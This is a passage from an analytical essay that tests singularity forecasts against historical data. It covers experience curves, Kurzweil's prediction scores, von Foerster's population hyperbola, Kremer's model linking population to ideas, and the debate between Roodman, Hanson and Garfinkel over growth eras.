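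A later hindcast, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found the same overlap. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest horizons, but few forecasts reached that far. Trend forecasts have therefore worked fairly well in a period when the input behind the trends kept growing. Critics of the singularity forecasts ask what happens when that input stops growing, and these tests include almost no such cases.

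### Do several technologies point to a singularity?

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues looked for singularities in the sense of points where a curve becomes infinite. They used data that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had collected on storing, transmitting and processing information, with two measures for each task. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. All six include only machines that broke a record, so they track the best performance available at the time.

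They fitted a family of curves in which one number, λ, sets the shape. Growth is exponential at λ = 0, and if λ is below zero, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In all six series λ was significantly below zero, which means doubling times had been getting shorter. Kurzweil was right that information technology had improved faster than a simple exponential.

But the team could not tell from the data which kind of faster growth this was. They compared the curve that reaches infinity with Kurzweil's double exponential, which stays finite at every date, and with a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break, after which the growth rate is higher but constant. A standard score that penalizes extra parameters slightly favoured the pair in five of the six series, and the double exponential did worse than the curve that reaches infinity in four, but the differences were too small to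 choose between them. The records are therefore consistent with a singularity, with growth that keeps accelerating but stays finite, and with a single past speed-up that is already over. Nagy and colleagues also found the singularity dates too uncertain to be useful, and they caution that they tested how well the curves fit the past, not how well they forecast.

The six series are still some of the best evidence for the fourth condition, a record of substitutions that left the trend intact. Storage went from punch cards to magnetic tape, magnetic disks and optical disks, and long-distance transmission went from single wires to coaxial and then optical cable. Progress continued through these changes and even got faster. But in each case, engineers, companies and budgets remained available to develop the new device. The record therefore makes it more likely that engineers will find a successor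 to the silicon chip. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if the number of engineers or their budgets stopped growing, because the series include no long period in which either did.

### Kurzweil's own predictions

Kurzweil's forecasts are a different kind of test because he published them before anyone knew the outcome. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and counted 86% as entirely or essentially correct.

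Independent readers have been much less generous, though the best-documented score concerns a different year. Volunteers recruited through the website LessWrong judged 105 of his predictions for 2019, with results that Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports:

| Verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
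| False | 52% |

On the more generous count, 24% of the predictions for 2019 came true. Slashdot also reports that they did considerably worse than the predictions for 2009, so the gap between 86% and 24% comes partly from looking ten years further ahead, not only from Kurzweil's leniency.

The rest depends on how people read the predictions. A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, an earlier assessment of the 2009 predictions, suggests two reasons for disagreement. Where Kurzweil was unclear, readers may have judged something he didn't mean, which lowers his score because most arbitrary predictions are false. Where he was vague, whether readers find the prediction true depends on how sympathetic they are. Kurzweil is presumably his own most sympathetic reader, so his own score of 86% deserves less weight than the volunteers' scores.

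Kurzweil himself treats timing as crucial, which is a reason to mark a prediction as false even if it was only early. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he says he began studying rates of technological change because many technology businesses build what they intended but fail by releasing it at the wrong time.

The failures that Slashdot lists have little to do with the price of computing. Kurzweil expected that by 2019 telephone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye, realistic enough to fool people about who was in the room. He also expected fully convincing artificial touch to be widely available. Both predictions depend on more than the number of calculations that $1,000 buys, because engineers must also solve other problems and people must want the product. His forecast of a singularity similarly assumes that cheap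 computing will change how people live, and judging by the 2019 scores, he has often expected such changes too early.

### Does the objection also rule out steady growth?

If the critics are right that a change of resources voids a forecast of explosive growth, it should also void the ordinary forecast that output will keep growing by 2 or 3% a year. Both forecasts extend past trends that depend on the same people, energy and research effort. In a passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil says most people make this mistake when they expect progress to continue at the rate they have recently experienced.

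Holden Karnofsky argues in his *most important century ebook* that growth has been fairly steady for the last few generations but has accelerated greatly over a longer period. Today's rate is close to the highest in history, and it can't last. At 2% a year, output would grow by a factor of 10⁶⁸ in about 7,900 years. That is very roughly the number of atoms in the galaxy, so each atom would have to provide about as much value as the whole world economy does now.

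Karnofsky is right that steady growth is not the historical norm and can't last forever. But a limit thousands of years away has little bearing on 2045, and a forecaster who expects 2.5% growth for the next twenty years can ignore it.

A hyperbolic forecast also fails much more badly than a steady one when a resource stops growing. If steady growth turns out to be 1.25% a year instead of 2.5%, output after twenty years is about 22% below the forecast. In the earlier example of technology and population, a halt in population growth in year 750 reduced the level in year 1000 from infinity to 10.9. Someone who knows only that an old resource is weakening has good reason to prefer the steady forecast, even though both rest on extrapolation.

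That advantage disappears if the new resource is stronger than the old one. If AI systems can do the work of researchers and companies can run as many copies as they can afford, a forecast of 2 or 3% growth could be far too low. Two centuries of growth produced by human researchers would not rule this out. Critics who argue that the conditions behind past growth have changed therefore can't cite past steady growth as proof that no explosion will happen.

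The same applies to forecasts of decline. Modis concluded in 2002 that change was at its peak and would soon begin to slow, and in his 2024 paper he finds no reason to revise that view. He too extends a curve from data that human inventors produced.

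## Population growth as the source of ideas

World population is a long trend whose driving input changed after someone had published a forecast, a case missing from the cost hindcasts. In 1960 von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Crowding usually slows the growth of an animal population, because individuals compete for food. The three engineers proposed that a larger human population would instead grow faster, because people can communicate and act together against nature almost as a single player.

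Von Foerster and his coauthors let the growth rate depend on population raised to some power, then fitted that power and the date when population would become infinite to the data. The best fit was almost exactly the hyperbola C/(T − t), with C at 179 billion person-years and T, the date of infinity, at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The .87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, so the exact day was a joke. The curve fitted the data well, typically deviating by about 7% over two thousand years.

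They knew that population could not become infinite, and wanted to provoke a debate about birth control. But they argued that technology had kept up with population for over a hundred generations, through several technological revolutions, and would do so for at least three more generations.

### When population left the curve

The formula gives a population of 54 billion for the middle of 2023, when the actual population was 8.06 billion. Sources disagree about when the forecast went wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *1960* (2019), calls 1960 the last year in which the equations held. But Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University published an article in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead of the forecast in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* puts the failure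 at around 2000.

Separating growth rates from totals removes much of the disagreement. The actual figures below come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the others come from von Foerster's formula.

| Decade | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual | Billions at end, formula | Billions at end, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.31 | 3.69 |
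| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.01 | 4.45 |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% | 5.10 | 5.33 |

Population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s and was well below the formula's forecast by the 1980s, but total population stayed above the forecast into the 1990s because it was already above it at the start of the period. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was still accurate for about 25 years after the acceleration ended.

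### From people to ideas and back

Von Foerster's group assumed that having more people helps a population grow, but did not explain how. The economist Michael Kremer derived the same curve from three assumptions about people, ideas and food.

1. Every person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Everyone can use an invention once it exists: a thousand farmers need a thousand ploughs, but somebody has to invent the plough only once. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population, A′/A = gP, where A is the level of technology, P is population and g is research productivity per person.
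2. Better technology raises output, but the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output is Y = AP^α, with α between 0 and 1, and income per person is AP^(α−1).
3. Population rises when income per person is above a subsistence level and falls when income is below it. Kremer first assumes that this adjustment is immediate, so income never leaves subsistence.

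If income per person stays constant, AP^(α−1) is constant too, and population has to grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. With α at two thirds, a value Kremer uses, that is three times as fast. Combining this with the first assumption gives

P′/P = gP/(1 − α), or P′ = aP² with a = g/(1 − α).

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, which requires all three assumptions. For instance, if the rate of new ideas didn't depend on the number of people, population would grow exponentially.

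One objection is that invention has never been spread evenly over the human race. A few places, such as classical Greece, Song China and industrial England, contributed far more than their share, while some very populous countries have recently contributed little. Kremer accepts that institutions and income affect how inventive people are, and that these effects may well dominate any comparison between countries or over a century or two, but he expects them to average out over millennia. Comparing modern countries wouldn't test the model anyway, because ideas spread between countries. Belgium is rich because it uses technology invented all over the world, not because it has many inventors of its own.

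### The record since one million BC

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods, starting a million years ago, when there were an estimated 125,000 people. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by 2% a year. Each additional billion people was associated with an increase of about 0.52 percentage points in the annual growth rate, and the fitted growth rate at zero population was practically zero, as it should be under the model. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in the population growth rate.

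Kremer's coefficient corresponds to a C of 191 billion person-years, close to von Foerster's 179 billion. Starting from the 1960 population of 3.02 billion, it implies that population would become infinite around 2023.

The early population figures are poor. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) points out that the three oldest come from Edward Deevey, whose estimates cite no sources and never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. But Kremer gets almost the same coefficient, 0.54, from the data after 200 BC alone. A more serious weakness is that recent centuries dominate that result. In the simplest version of his regression, the link between population and its growth rate is not statistically significant from the decline of Rome until about 1000, and it disappears again with the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. The link remains when he gives long periods more weight, with good reason, since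 bad years average out over them.

I think the figures show that population growth accelerated over the long run. They fit a hyperbola but don't rule out other curves. Karnofsky, who relies on the same loop, is about as cautious in *A note on historical economic growth*, where he calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit".

### Regions cut off by rising seas

A time series can't easily show that more people caused more ideas, because population and technology rose together. Kremer therefore looked for places that had no contact with each other. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, the sea covered the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island. If all of them began with similar technology and population density, the largest had the most inventors and its technology should have advanced fastest.

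By 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. If technology were unrelated to initial population, there would be a 1 in 24 chance that ranking the four regions still inhabited by technology would match their order by land area.

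Kremer also used the model to predict population density. He chose the research productivity that gives the correct density for the Old World, then used it to calculate the densities of the other three regions.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
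| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. The calculation also requires an effect of population on growth about six times as strong as the one Kremer found in the time series. He suggests that the starting population may have been larger than he assumed and that sub-Saharan Africa perhaps shouldn't count as part of the connected Old World. Together, these changes raise the predicted figure for the Americas to about 0.2, which is still too low.

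The ranking is better evidence, though there are only four regions and historians knew the order long before Kremer tested it. Land area could also have mattered because a bigger landmass has more kinds of plants and animals that people can farm, and farming supports both dense populations and specialized crafts. The test counts against the idea that technology advanced at the same pace regardless of conditions, but it can't separate the effect of having more inventors from the other advantages of size.

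### What falling birth rates removed

Kremer's third assumption is the one that stopped holding. For most of history, people with more to eat had more surviving children. But in the last two centuries, people have had fewer as incomes rose, first in the richer countries and then in most others. This change is called the demographic transition. Kremer lists several explanations, including that when wages are higher, parents give up more income for the time they spend raising children. *Biogeography and Economic Development* (2002) summarizes a model by Oded Galor and David Weil in which technological progress eventually leads parents to have fewer children and educate them more.

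The more general version of Kremer's model includes the transition. In his equations, technology grows faster as population rises, but births can't speed up without limit, so output eventually outpaces population and income per person rises above the subsistence level. He then adds, based on evidence, that fertility falls at high incomes, which slows population growth. He deserves little credit for predicting this slowdown, since it had begun over twenty years before he wrote, but it means the mechanism behind hyperbolic growth is compatible with that growth ending.

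By about 1991, von Foerster's curve required world population to double every 25 years, faster than it ever has, and the required doubling time was still shrinking. Human biology would have forced population off the curve before 2026 even if everyone had wanted large families. If population had instead grown at some constant maximum rate, technology would still have accelerated, but without reaching infinity on any particular date. The fall in fertility removed that acceleration too.

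The worked example from the first section shows how much each change costs. There, technology and population rise in step until year 750, when technology stands at 4 and grows by 0.4% a year. (In Kremer's model population rises faster than technology, but the example is easier to follow with the two in proportion.) What happens by year 1000 depends on what population does next:

| Population after year 750 | Technology's growth in year 1000 | Level in year 1000 |
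|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising in step with technology | infinite | infinite |
| Grows by a steady 0.4% a year | 1.1% | 22 |
| Stays constant | 0.4% | 11 |
| Stays constant, and ideas get harder to find | 0.25% | 9 |
| Falls by 1% a year | 0.03% | 6 |

The fourth row uses an equation that Kremer takes from the economist Charles Jones, A′ = gPA^φ, with φ set to 0.4 instead of 1. Existing technology still helps inventors, but less than proportionally, so technology's growth rate falls when population is constant. In the last row, technology never quite reaches 6. If world population peaks and then shrinks, as most projections imply, the last row may describe the long-run future better than the third.

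These rows give total population, but ideas come from the people who have the time and training to look for them. A constant population can supply more researchers every year as long as a growing share of it goes into research, which is roughly what has happened in rich countries. Smaller, better-educated families would help raise that share. But the share can't exceed 100%, so raising it can only postpone the effect of a constant population.

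In *1960*, Alexander describes this change as the loss of the old way to turn wealth into inventors. Wealth used to produce food, which produced more people, but now it mostly produces machines, and "tractors can't invent things". He adds that AI might eventually restore the link.

### Fossil fuels and the peak of 2030

The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the population record from 10,000 BC to 2023. He finds four periods:

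- Until about 3000 BC population grew exponentially, by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 2,800 years. (The abstract of his preprint gives 2,080 years, but only 2,800 agrees with his other constants.)
- From 3000 BC to about 1700 growth was faster than exponential. The growth rate was a constant plus a part proportional to population.
- From about 1700 to 2000 the same equation holds with different constants. The part proportional to population soon dominates, and the curve is practically a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030.
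- Since 2000 population has fallen below that hyperbola.

The curve for the second period also goes to infinity, but in the year 3130. This undermines the claim that hyperbolic forecasts would have worked centuries ago. Von Foerster's group wrote that Elizabeth I could have predicted the critical date to within 110 years, and Alexander imagines economists in ancient Egypt and Rome using their own data on world output to predict a date in the early twenty-first century. On Yakovenko's fit, a forecaster in Elizabeth's time who extended the trend correctly would have missed von Foerster's date by 1,100 years. Something changed around 1700 that roughly quadrupled the speed of growth, and no one could have foreseen it from earlier data.

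Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels. Between 1700 and 2000, carbon dioxide in the air rose almost linearly with population, by 17.7 parts per million for every additional billion people. In his account, fuel allowed the population to grow, and a larger population extracted more fuel.

The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks. More people with more machines burn more fuel, so carbon dioxide would rise with population whether or not fuel had caused the growth. The timing is also a problem. In Kremer's regional figures, world population grew by 290 million between 1700 and 1800. China, which then had no industry powered by fossil fuels, accounts for 170 million of that, growing from 160 to 330 million. Coal may explain much of the growth after 1850, but it can't have started the acceleration in China, where most of the extra people lived.

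For the years since 2000, Yakovenko borrows a formula that physicists use for curves that approach a crossing and then bend away. With C at 263 billion person-years and t in years,

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²).

Far from 2030, this closely follows the old hyperbola. Near 2030, the added 32² keeps the denominator above zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion that year and then declines. He attributes this departure from the hyperbola to the length of a human life, arguing that population can't grow substantially in much less time than that.

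Yakovenko's predicted peak is almost certainly too low and too early. His last data point, from the World Bank, is 8.062 billion in mid-2023, when the world was adding around 70 million people a year. At that pace, population passed 8.23 billion towards the end of 2025 and will be near 8.5 billion in 2030. The United Nations' 2024 projections, which he cites, put the peak in the mid-2080s. He replies that the UN has been moving its date closer and that a delay of a decade or two would hardly matter on the scale of history, but the UN's date is more than fifty years after his.

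His prediction for the years after the peak is even less plausible. The formula is symmetrical, so population would have to fall as fast as it rose, to 5.82 billion by 2062, an average loss of 75 million people a year. About 60 million people now die each year, so at today's number of deaths, population couldn't fall that fast even if nobody had children. Deaths will increase as the population ages, but births would still have to almost stop.

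His formula also has population growth peaking at about 1.6% a year in 1998, whereas in Kremer's figures it reached 2.0% in the 1960s. As with von Foerster's curve, a close fit to total population hides a poor fit to the growth rate, and a forecast of a peak depends on the growth rate.

Other fitted curves give very different peaks. Bradshaw et al. (2026) distinguish an earlier phase, when the population grew faster as it got larger, from the present one, when it grows more slowly as it gets larger. They fit a logistic-type model to the present phase and get a maximum of 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076. The two teams agree that hyperbolic growth is over, but their forecasts differ by about four billion people and forty years. The UN's demographers work from births and deaths at each age instead of fitting a curve to the total population, so I'd trust their projection more.

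### What the failed date refutes

Population's departure from the curve shows that at least one link in the loop failed, but not which one. The link from output to people failed, because parents chose to have fewer children as incomes rose. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the departure to the missing limit on resources, but if food or land had run out, incomes would have fallen back towards subsistence.

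So the failure of the predicted date doesn't count against the link from people to ideas, though other evidence counts against its simplest form. If the growth rate of technology were strictly proportional to population, it should have more than tripled between 1900 and 1990, as population did. Income per person was growing by about 2% a year at the end of the nineteenth century, so it should have been growing by more than 6% a year at the end of the twentieth. Kremer himself says the rate certainly hadn't risen above 3.5%.

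He avoids the conflict by using Jones's more general equation, which gives population and existing technology separate exponents. He calculates the two exponents from two facts, the long acceleration before the transition and the steady growth after it. With two exponents chosen to match two facts, the fit is guaranteed, so it shows that the theory can be reconciled with recent history but doesn't test it. His comparison of isolated regions remains the best independent support for the claim that more people produce more ideas.

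The distinction would have been useful in 1960. The world total still fitted the hyperbola very well then, but a forecaster who knew that the trend depended on richer people having more children could have checked whether people who were already rich were doing so. In Kremer's figures, Europe's population grew by 0.85% a year from 1875 to 1900, 0.75% from 1900 to 1925 and 0.37% from 1925 to 1950. Two world wars and emigration explain part of the slowdown, but European families had also been getting smaller for decades.

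## One accelerating curve or several growth eras

Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, could have kept accelerating after population stopped accelerating, because income per person can rise while families shrink. If a single process has driven output since the first farms, a forecaster may be able to extend the curve even after one resource stops contributing to growth. But if growth came in separate eras that relied on different resources, a forecaster can learn little about the next era from the growth of the last one.

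### A single curve with random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted one equation to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He was an economist at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In simplified form, the equation is

growth rate = s × (output)^B + δ + random shock

s sets the overall speed, δ is a small constant loss as tools wear out and people forget techniques, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. B equals Sandberg's exponent φ minus 1, so growth is exponential if B is 0. If B is above 0 and output is large enough to outgrow the losses, output heads for a singularity in the infinite-curve sense. B = 1 gives von Foerster's hyperbola.

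The shocks act continuously and growth builds on them, so a plague or an early invention affects all later output. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a plain-language account of the same work, shows twenty simulated histories with the same starting point. In one, output explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE.

His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Without shocks or losses, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1/(B × g), where g is the current growth rate. With growth at 3% a year, that is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. The first doubling takes 19 years, the next 13, then 9, then 6. After ten doublings, output is about a thousand times larger and just over a year remains.

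Counting 61 years from 2019 gives 2080, but Roodman's median date is 2047. The dates differ because his depends on the level of output, not its current growth rate. For the curve to reach infinity in 2047, output had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. In his data, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7% a year, which is little more than half that.

Roodman's median date for the singularity has also moved later as data were added. It is 2031 when he ends his series in 2000, and 2047 with 19 more years of data. His 95% range is 16 years either side of 2047, but this covers only the imprecision of the fit, not the possibility that the equation is wrong.

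### What Roodman takes from it

Roodman concludes that if the long-run pattern continues, another economic explosion will come, most plausibly through AI. He thinks it could be very large, but he doesn't expect infinite output. He also thinks that growth that feeds on itself is unstable, so an economy can collapse as well as explode. When he adds natural resources that production uses up, his simulated economy takes off about a thousand years earlier and then collapses to nothing.

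Roodman also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Standard growth models, which go back to Robert Solow's work in the 1950s, produce steady growth because their builders assume that labour and technology grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. He drops that assumption in an example where labour, capital, skills and technology all start at 1 and output is 1. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment in the next generation is four times as large, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output reaches 36.

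This fairly answers the objection that the curve is merely fitted to data points. But in his example, labour grows because output grows, and the demographic transition broke that link.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides two million years of output into a few spells of exponential growth, which he calls modes. A new mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the economy, and overall growth speeds up once that part is large. In one version Hanson simply adds four exponentials together. In the other, which he prefers, he combines three and includes a parameter for how abruptly each takes over. Hanson's May 2000 draft gives these doubling times:

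| Mode | Four-mode version | Three-mode version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

He reports an average error of 1.8% for the four-mode version, against 10% for the best hyperbola. The comparison isn't quite fair, since four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three.

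To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that each transition resembles earlier ones in how many times output doubles before a new mode takes over and in how much the doubling time then shrinks, so he uses past values as samples to estimate the next ones. In the three-mode version, the doubling time shrank by a factor of roughly 240 from hunting to farming and 150 from farming to industry. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by factors of this size gives a next mode in which the economy doubles every one to two and a half weeks.

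Two transitions are very few, so Hanson adds a third by comparing hunting with the evolution of animal brains, the largest of which doubled in size about every 34 million years. This gives another factor of about 150, but brain size isn't economic output. The narrow range also depends on the formula. In the four-mode version, the same method gives a doubling time between two and a half weeks and four years, and a transition date between 1963 and 2162.

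Hanson also tested his model using only data up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The match is impressive, but industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so this tested how well the model extends an existing mode, not whether it can predict a new one. His preferred version did worse, predicting 22-fold growth. It also has industry overtaking the older economy in 2020, which by his formula means growth of about 5.5% a year at that point, well above the actual rate.

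The abstract of the final version says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. Hanson is bolder in the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, where he expects a change, completed within five years, to an economy that doubles monthly or faster. He also admits there that the data on foragers and early farmers are poor.

### How good are the ancient figures?

Both models depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Hanson used an output series by the economic historian Brad DeLong, who still describes such figures to his students as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses" in his course notes, DeLong (2026), *WEEK 2*.

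Roodman built his output series by multiplying population by income per person. For 10,000 BCE, he took 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year, which gives $1.6 billion. Between the few early dates with income estimates, he assumed that income rose and fell with population. His income figures therefore fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the survivors of the Black Death in Europe got richer. Before 1500, the output series largely repeats the population series, so the two aren't independent evidence.

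Roodman takes his error estimates from a database for climate modellers. They are up to 100% either way in 10,000 BCE, 75% in the year 1 and 25% in 1700. He gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. Lowering all the figures in proportion to their uncertainty moved the median date only to 2050, and raising them moved it only to 2043.

But this test shifts all the figures in the same direction, and an error in a single year can distort the curve more. In Kremer's data, the population growth rate doubled after the year 1, from 0.037% to 0.073% a year. If the true population in the year 1 was one and a half times his figure, which is well inside the error range, the two rates become 0.041% and 0.048%, and most of the acceleration disappears.

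Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, centres his case on the quality of the early population data. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He looked for better evidence in archaeological data, including studies that use the number of radiocarbon-dated finds to estimate population. The data mostly show bursts of growth in particular regions, often around when intensive farming began there, and fit poorly with a steady worldwide acceleration. He gives about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data can't help decide the question at all.

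Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to population figures up to 1700 and found an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5, well below Kremer's value of 1. The range includes zero, so the pre-industrial figures are compatible with plain exponential growth.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had addressed the wrong question, because any exponent above zero still leads to a singularity. With growth at 3% a year, an exponent of 0.2 would put it 167 years away. Roodman is right about the mathematics, and Garfinkel's range includes many such values, but it doesn't favour them over zero. The early data alone therefore give a forecaster no good reason to expect a singularity rather than none, or the reverse.

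### Was the industrial revolution a separate event?

Growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel thinks this may have been a one-off transition between two kinds of economy. Before it, farming societies depended on plants and animals for energy, most people had no schooling, and organized research hardly existed. He describes the historian Robert Allen's account, in which expanding trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and income from the machines then funded further invention. If something like this is correct, the acceleration after 1700 didn't continue an older trend and needn't happen again.

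Roodman asks critics who propose another curve to state what errors they expect it to leave. Otherwise any curve fits, because the error term can absorb whatever the curve misses. If the errors are assumed to be independent, several misses in a row on the same side suggest that the curve has the wrong shape.

Roodman's own curve tends to underpredict output from 1820 to 1913 when it is fitted only to earlier data. He fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. That alone would be weak evidence, with a p-value of about 0.1 if equally extreme low results count too. But when he refitted the curve with each new figure, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. If the errors were independent, three such results in a row would occur somewhere in his fourteen tests only about 1% of the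 time. In the four most recent tests, all since 1990, actual output was low relative to the simulations. Roodman accepts that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, and says he is open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration in the discussion below Garfinkel's post. He agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. Dropping them removes one piece of evidence for acceleration, he argued, but farming societies still grew faster than foragers, and growth has still sped up since 1500. Because that speedup took centuries, it counts against a simple series of exponentials, in which the growth rate stays constant within each era.

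Christiano also argues that a model with three eras has more adjustable numbers than Roodman's, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He suspects that people take the eras seriously mainly because historians have long told the story that way, using much the same evidence that Garfinkel distrusts. And if seven features of society changed at about the same time, as Garfinkel says, that timing needs an explanation, because changes that arrived separately would add up to smooth acceleration.

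Garfinkel answers that a transition may take several hundred years and look messy up close. For instance, potatoes and maize from the Americas probably fed much of the population growth after 1500, a piece of luck that can't recur. He also points out that some modern countries stagnated for decades, then grew quickly once they removed an obstacle such as bad government. Their populations explain little of the difference. He considers the two readings about equally plausible.

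Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the early data, and Roodman's tests give him some support on the industrial revolution. Christiano's point about simplicity is less convincing because output was well above the simple model's predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has been below them in recent decades.

Some formal theories also divide growth into eras. In *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, Day and Walter model population, technology and social infrastructure as moving through distinct phases, and work out the chances that a phase gives way to another or collapses. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds distinct periods in the growth of productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. In his account, productivity rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, and in the distant past the size of that yearly increase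 changed from one period to the next.

### Extrapolating past a lost resource

If growth follows a single accelerating curve, a change of resource matters only if it breaks the loop in which output increases the inputs. Roodman's model with several inputs can be used to estimate how much losing population from this loop matters, which depends on how much harder technology gets to improve as it advances. With his illustrative numbers and population in the loop, growth is explosive unless each doubling of technology cuts what a given investment adds to it by a factor of more than about 500. If population instead grows at a fixed rate, regardless of output, that limit falls to about three.

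Roodman calculates a factor of eight from American data for 1930 to 2015. That is far below the first limit and above the second, so on these numbers growth explodes as long as extra output produces extra people, and settles towards a steady rate when it doesn't. His long-run fit, by contrast, implies that technology has hardly become harder to improve, in which case growth would explode even if extra output didn't produce extra people. But he gets that value by assuming that extra output has always increased every input, including population, and that assumption failed. To keep using the curve, a forecaster has to show that something else, such as machines that do people's work, has taken the place of population.

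If history consists of growth eras, the curve for world output can't be used to date a singularity. One would still be possible because, as Roodman points out, a cascade of Hanson's growth modes would also end in a singularity. If each mode lasts ten doublings and the next is 150 times faster, a mode that doubles output every 15 years lasts 150 years, its successor one year and the one after that less than two and a half days. Even with infinitely many modes, the total is just over 151 years. Hanson thinks the economy would hit physical limits first. The cascade would also need a new resource at every step, each arriving sooner than the last, and economic history contains only two such changes.

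Karnofsky accepts in *A note on historical economic growth* that there is no strong reason to expect growth eras to follow a regular pattern. He still thinks that history, whether read as one accelerating curve or as several eras, answers the objection that explosive growth would break with a long record of constant growth. He is right that large accelerations can happen, but this gives little idea of when they might.

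Constant percentage growth isn't a safe default either. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find strong evidence across countries that productivity rises by constant amounts, so its percentage growth slowly falls. If productivity grows by 1.5% this year and adds the same absolute amount every year after that, it will be 2.5 times today's level in a century. At a constant 1.5% a year, it would be 4.4 times today's level.

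If history is a series of growth eras, the next one might first appear as a small part of the economy that is growing unusually fast. In Hanson's account, a new mode is already growing at its own speed before it is large enough to affect the total. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. Christiano describes transitions similarly, with a small group outpacing the rest of the world until it makes up a large share of it. Someone in 1750 who wanted to foresee industrial growth would have learned more from the number of journals than from two thousand years of world output. But such signs are hard to interpret because, as Hanson notes, many processes grow faster than the economy and almost all of them slow down before they can transform it.

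## Energy supply and technological growth

Hanson's industrial era is also the era of coal, oil and gas. Most of the reliable figures on world output come from the last two centuries, and Kurzweil's chart of computing covers the twentieth century, when fossil fuel was cheap most of the time. David LePoire points out in *Potential Economic and Energy Indicators of Inflection in Complexity* that earlier societies lived on renewable energy, such as wood, wind and running water, while industrial society lives largely on fossil fuels that it is using up. If those fuels produced the acceleration, a curve fitted to output partly measures how fast people burned them.

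Economists faced the objection that growth depends on resources long before anyone applied it to a singularity. When *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that shortages would end industrial expansion, Robert Solow, Joseph Stiglitz and William Nordhaus replied that its model left out technological progress and the substitution of one resource for another. Julian Simon and Herman Kahn went further, arguing that growth depends only on human ingenuity. Ayres (2006), in *Turning Point*, names Kurzweil among those who later updated that argument.

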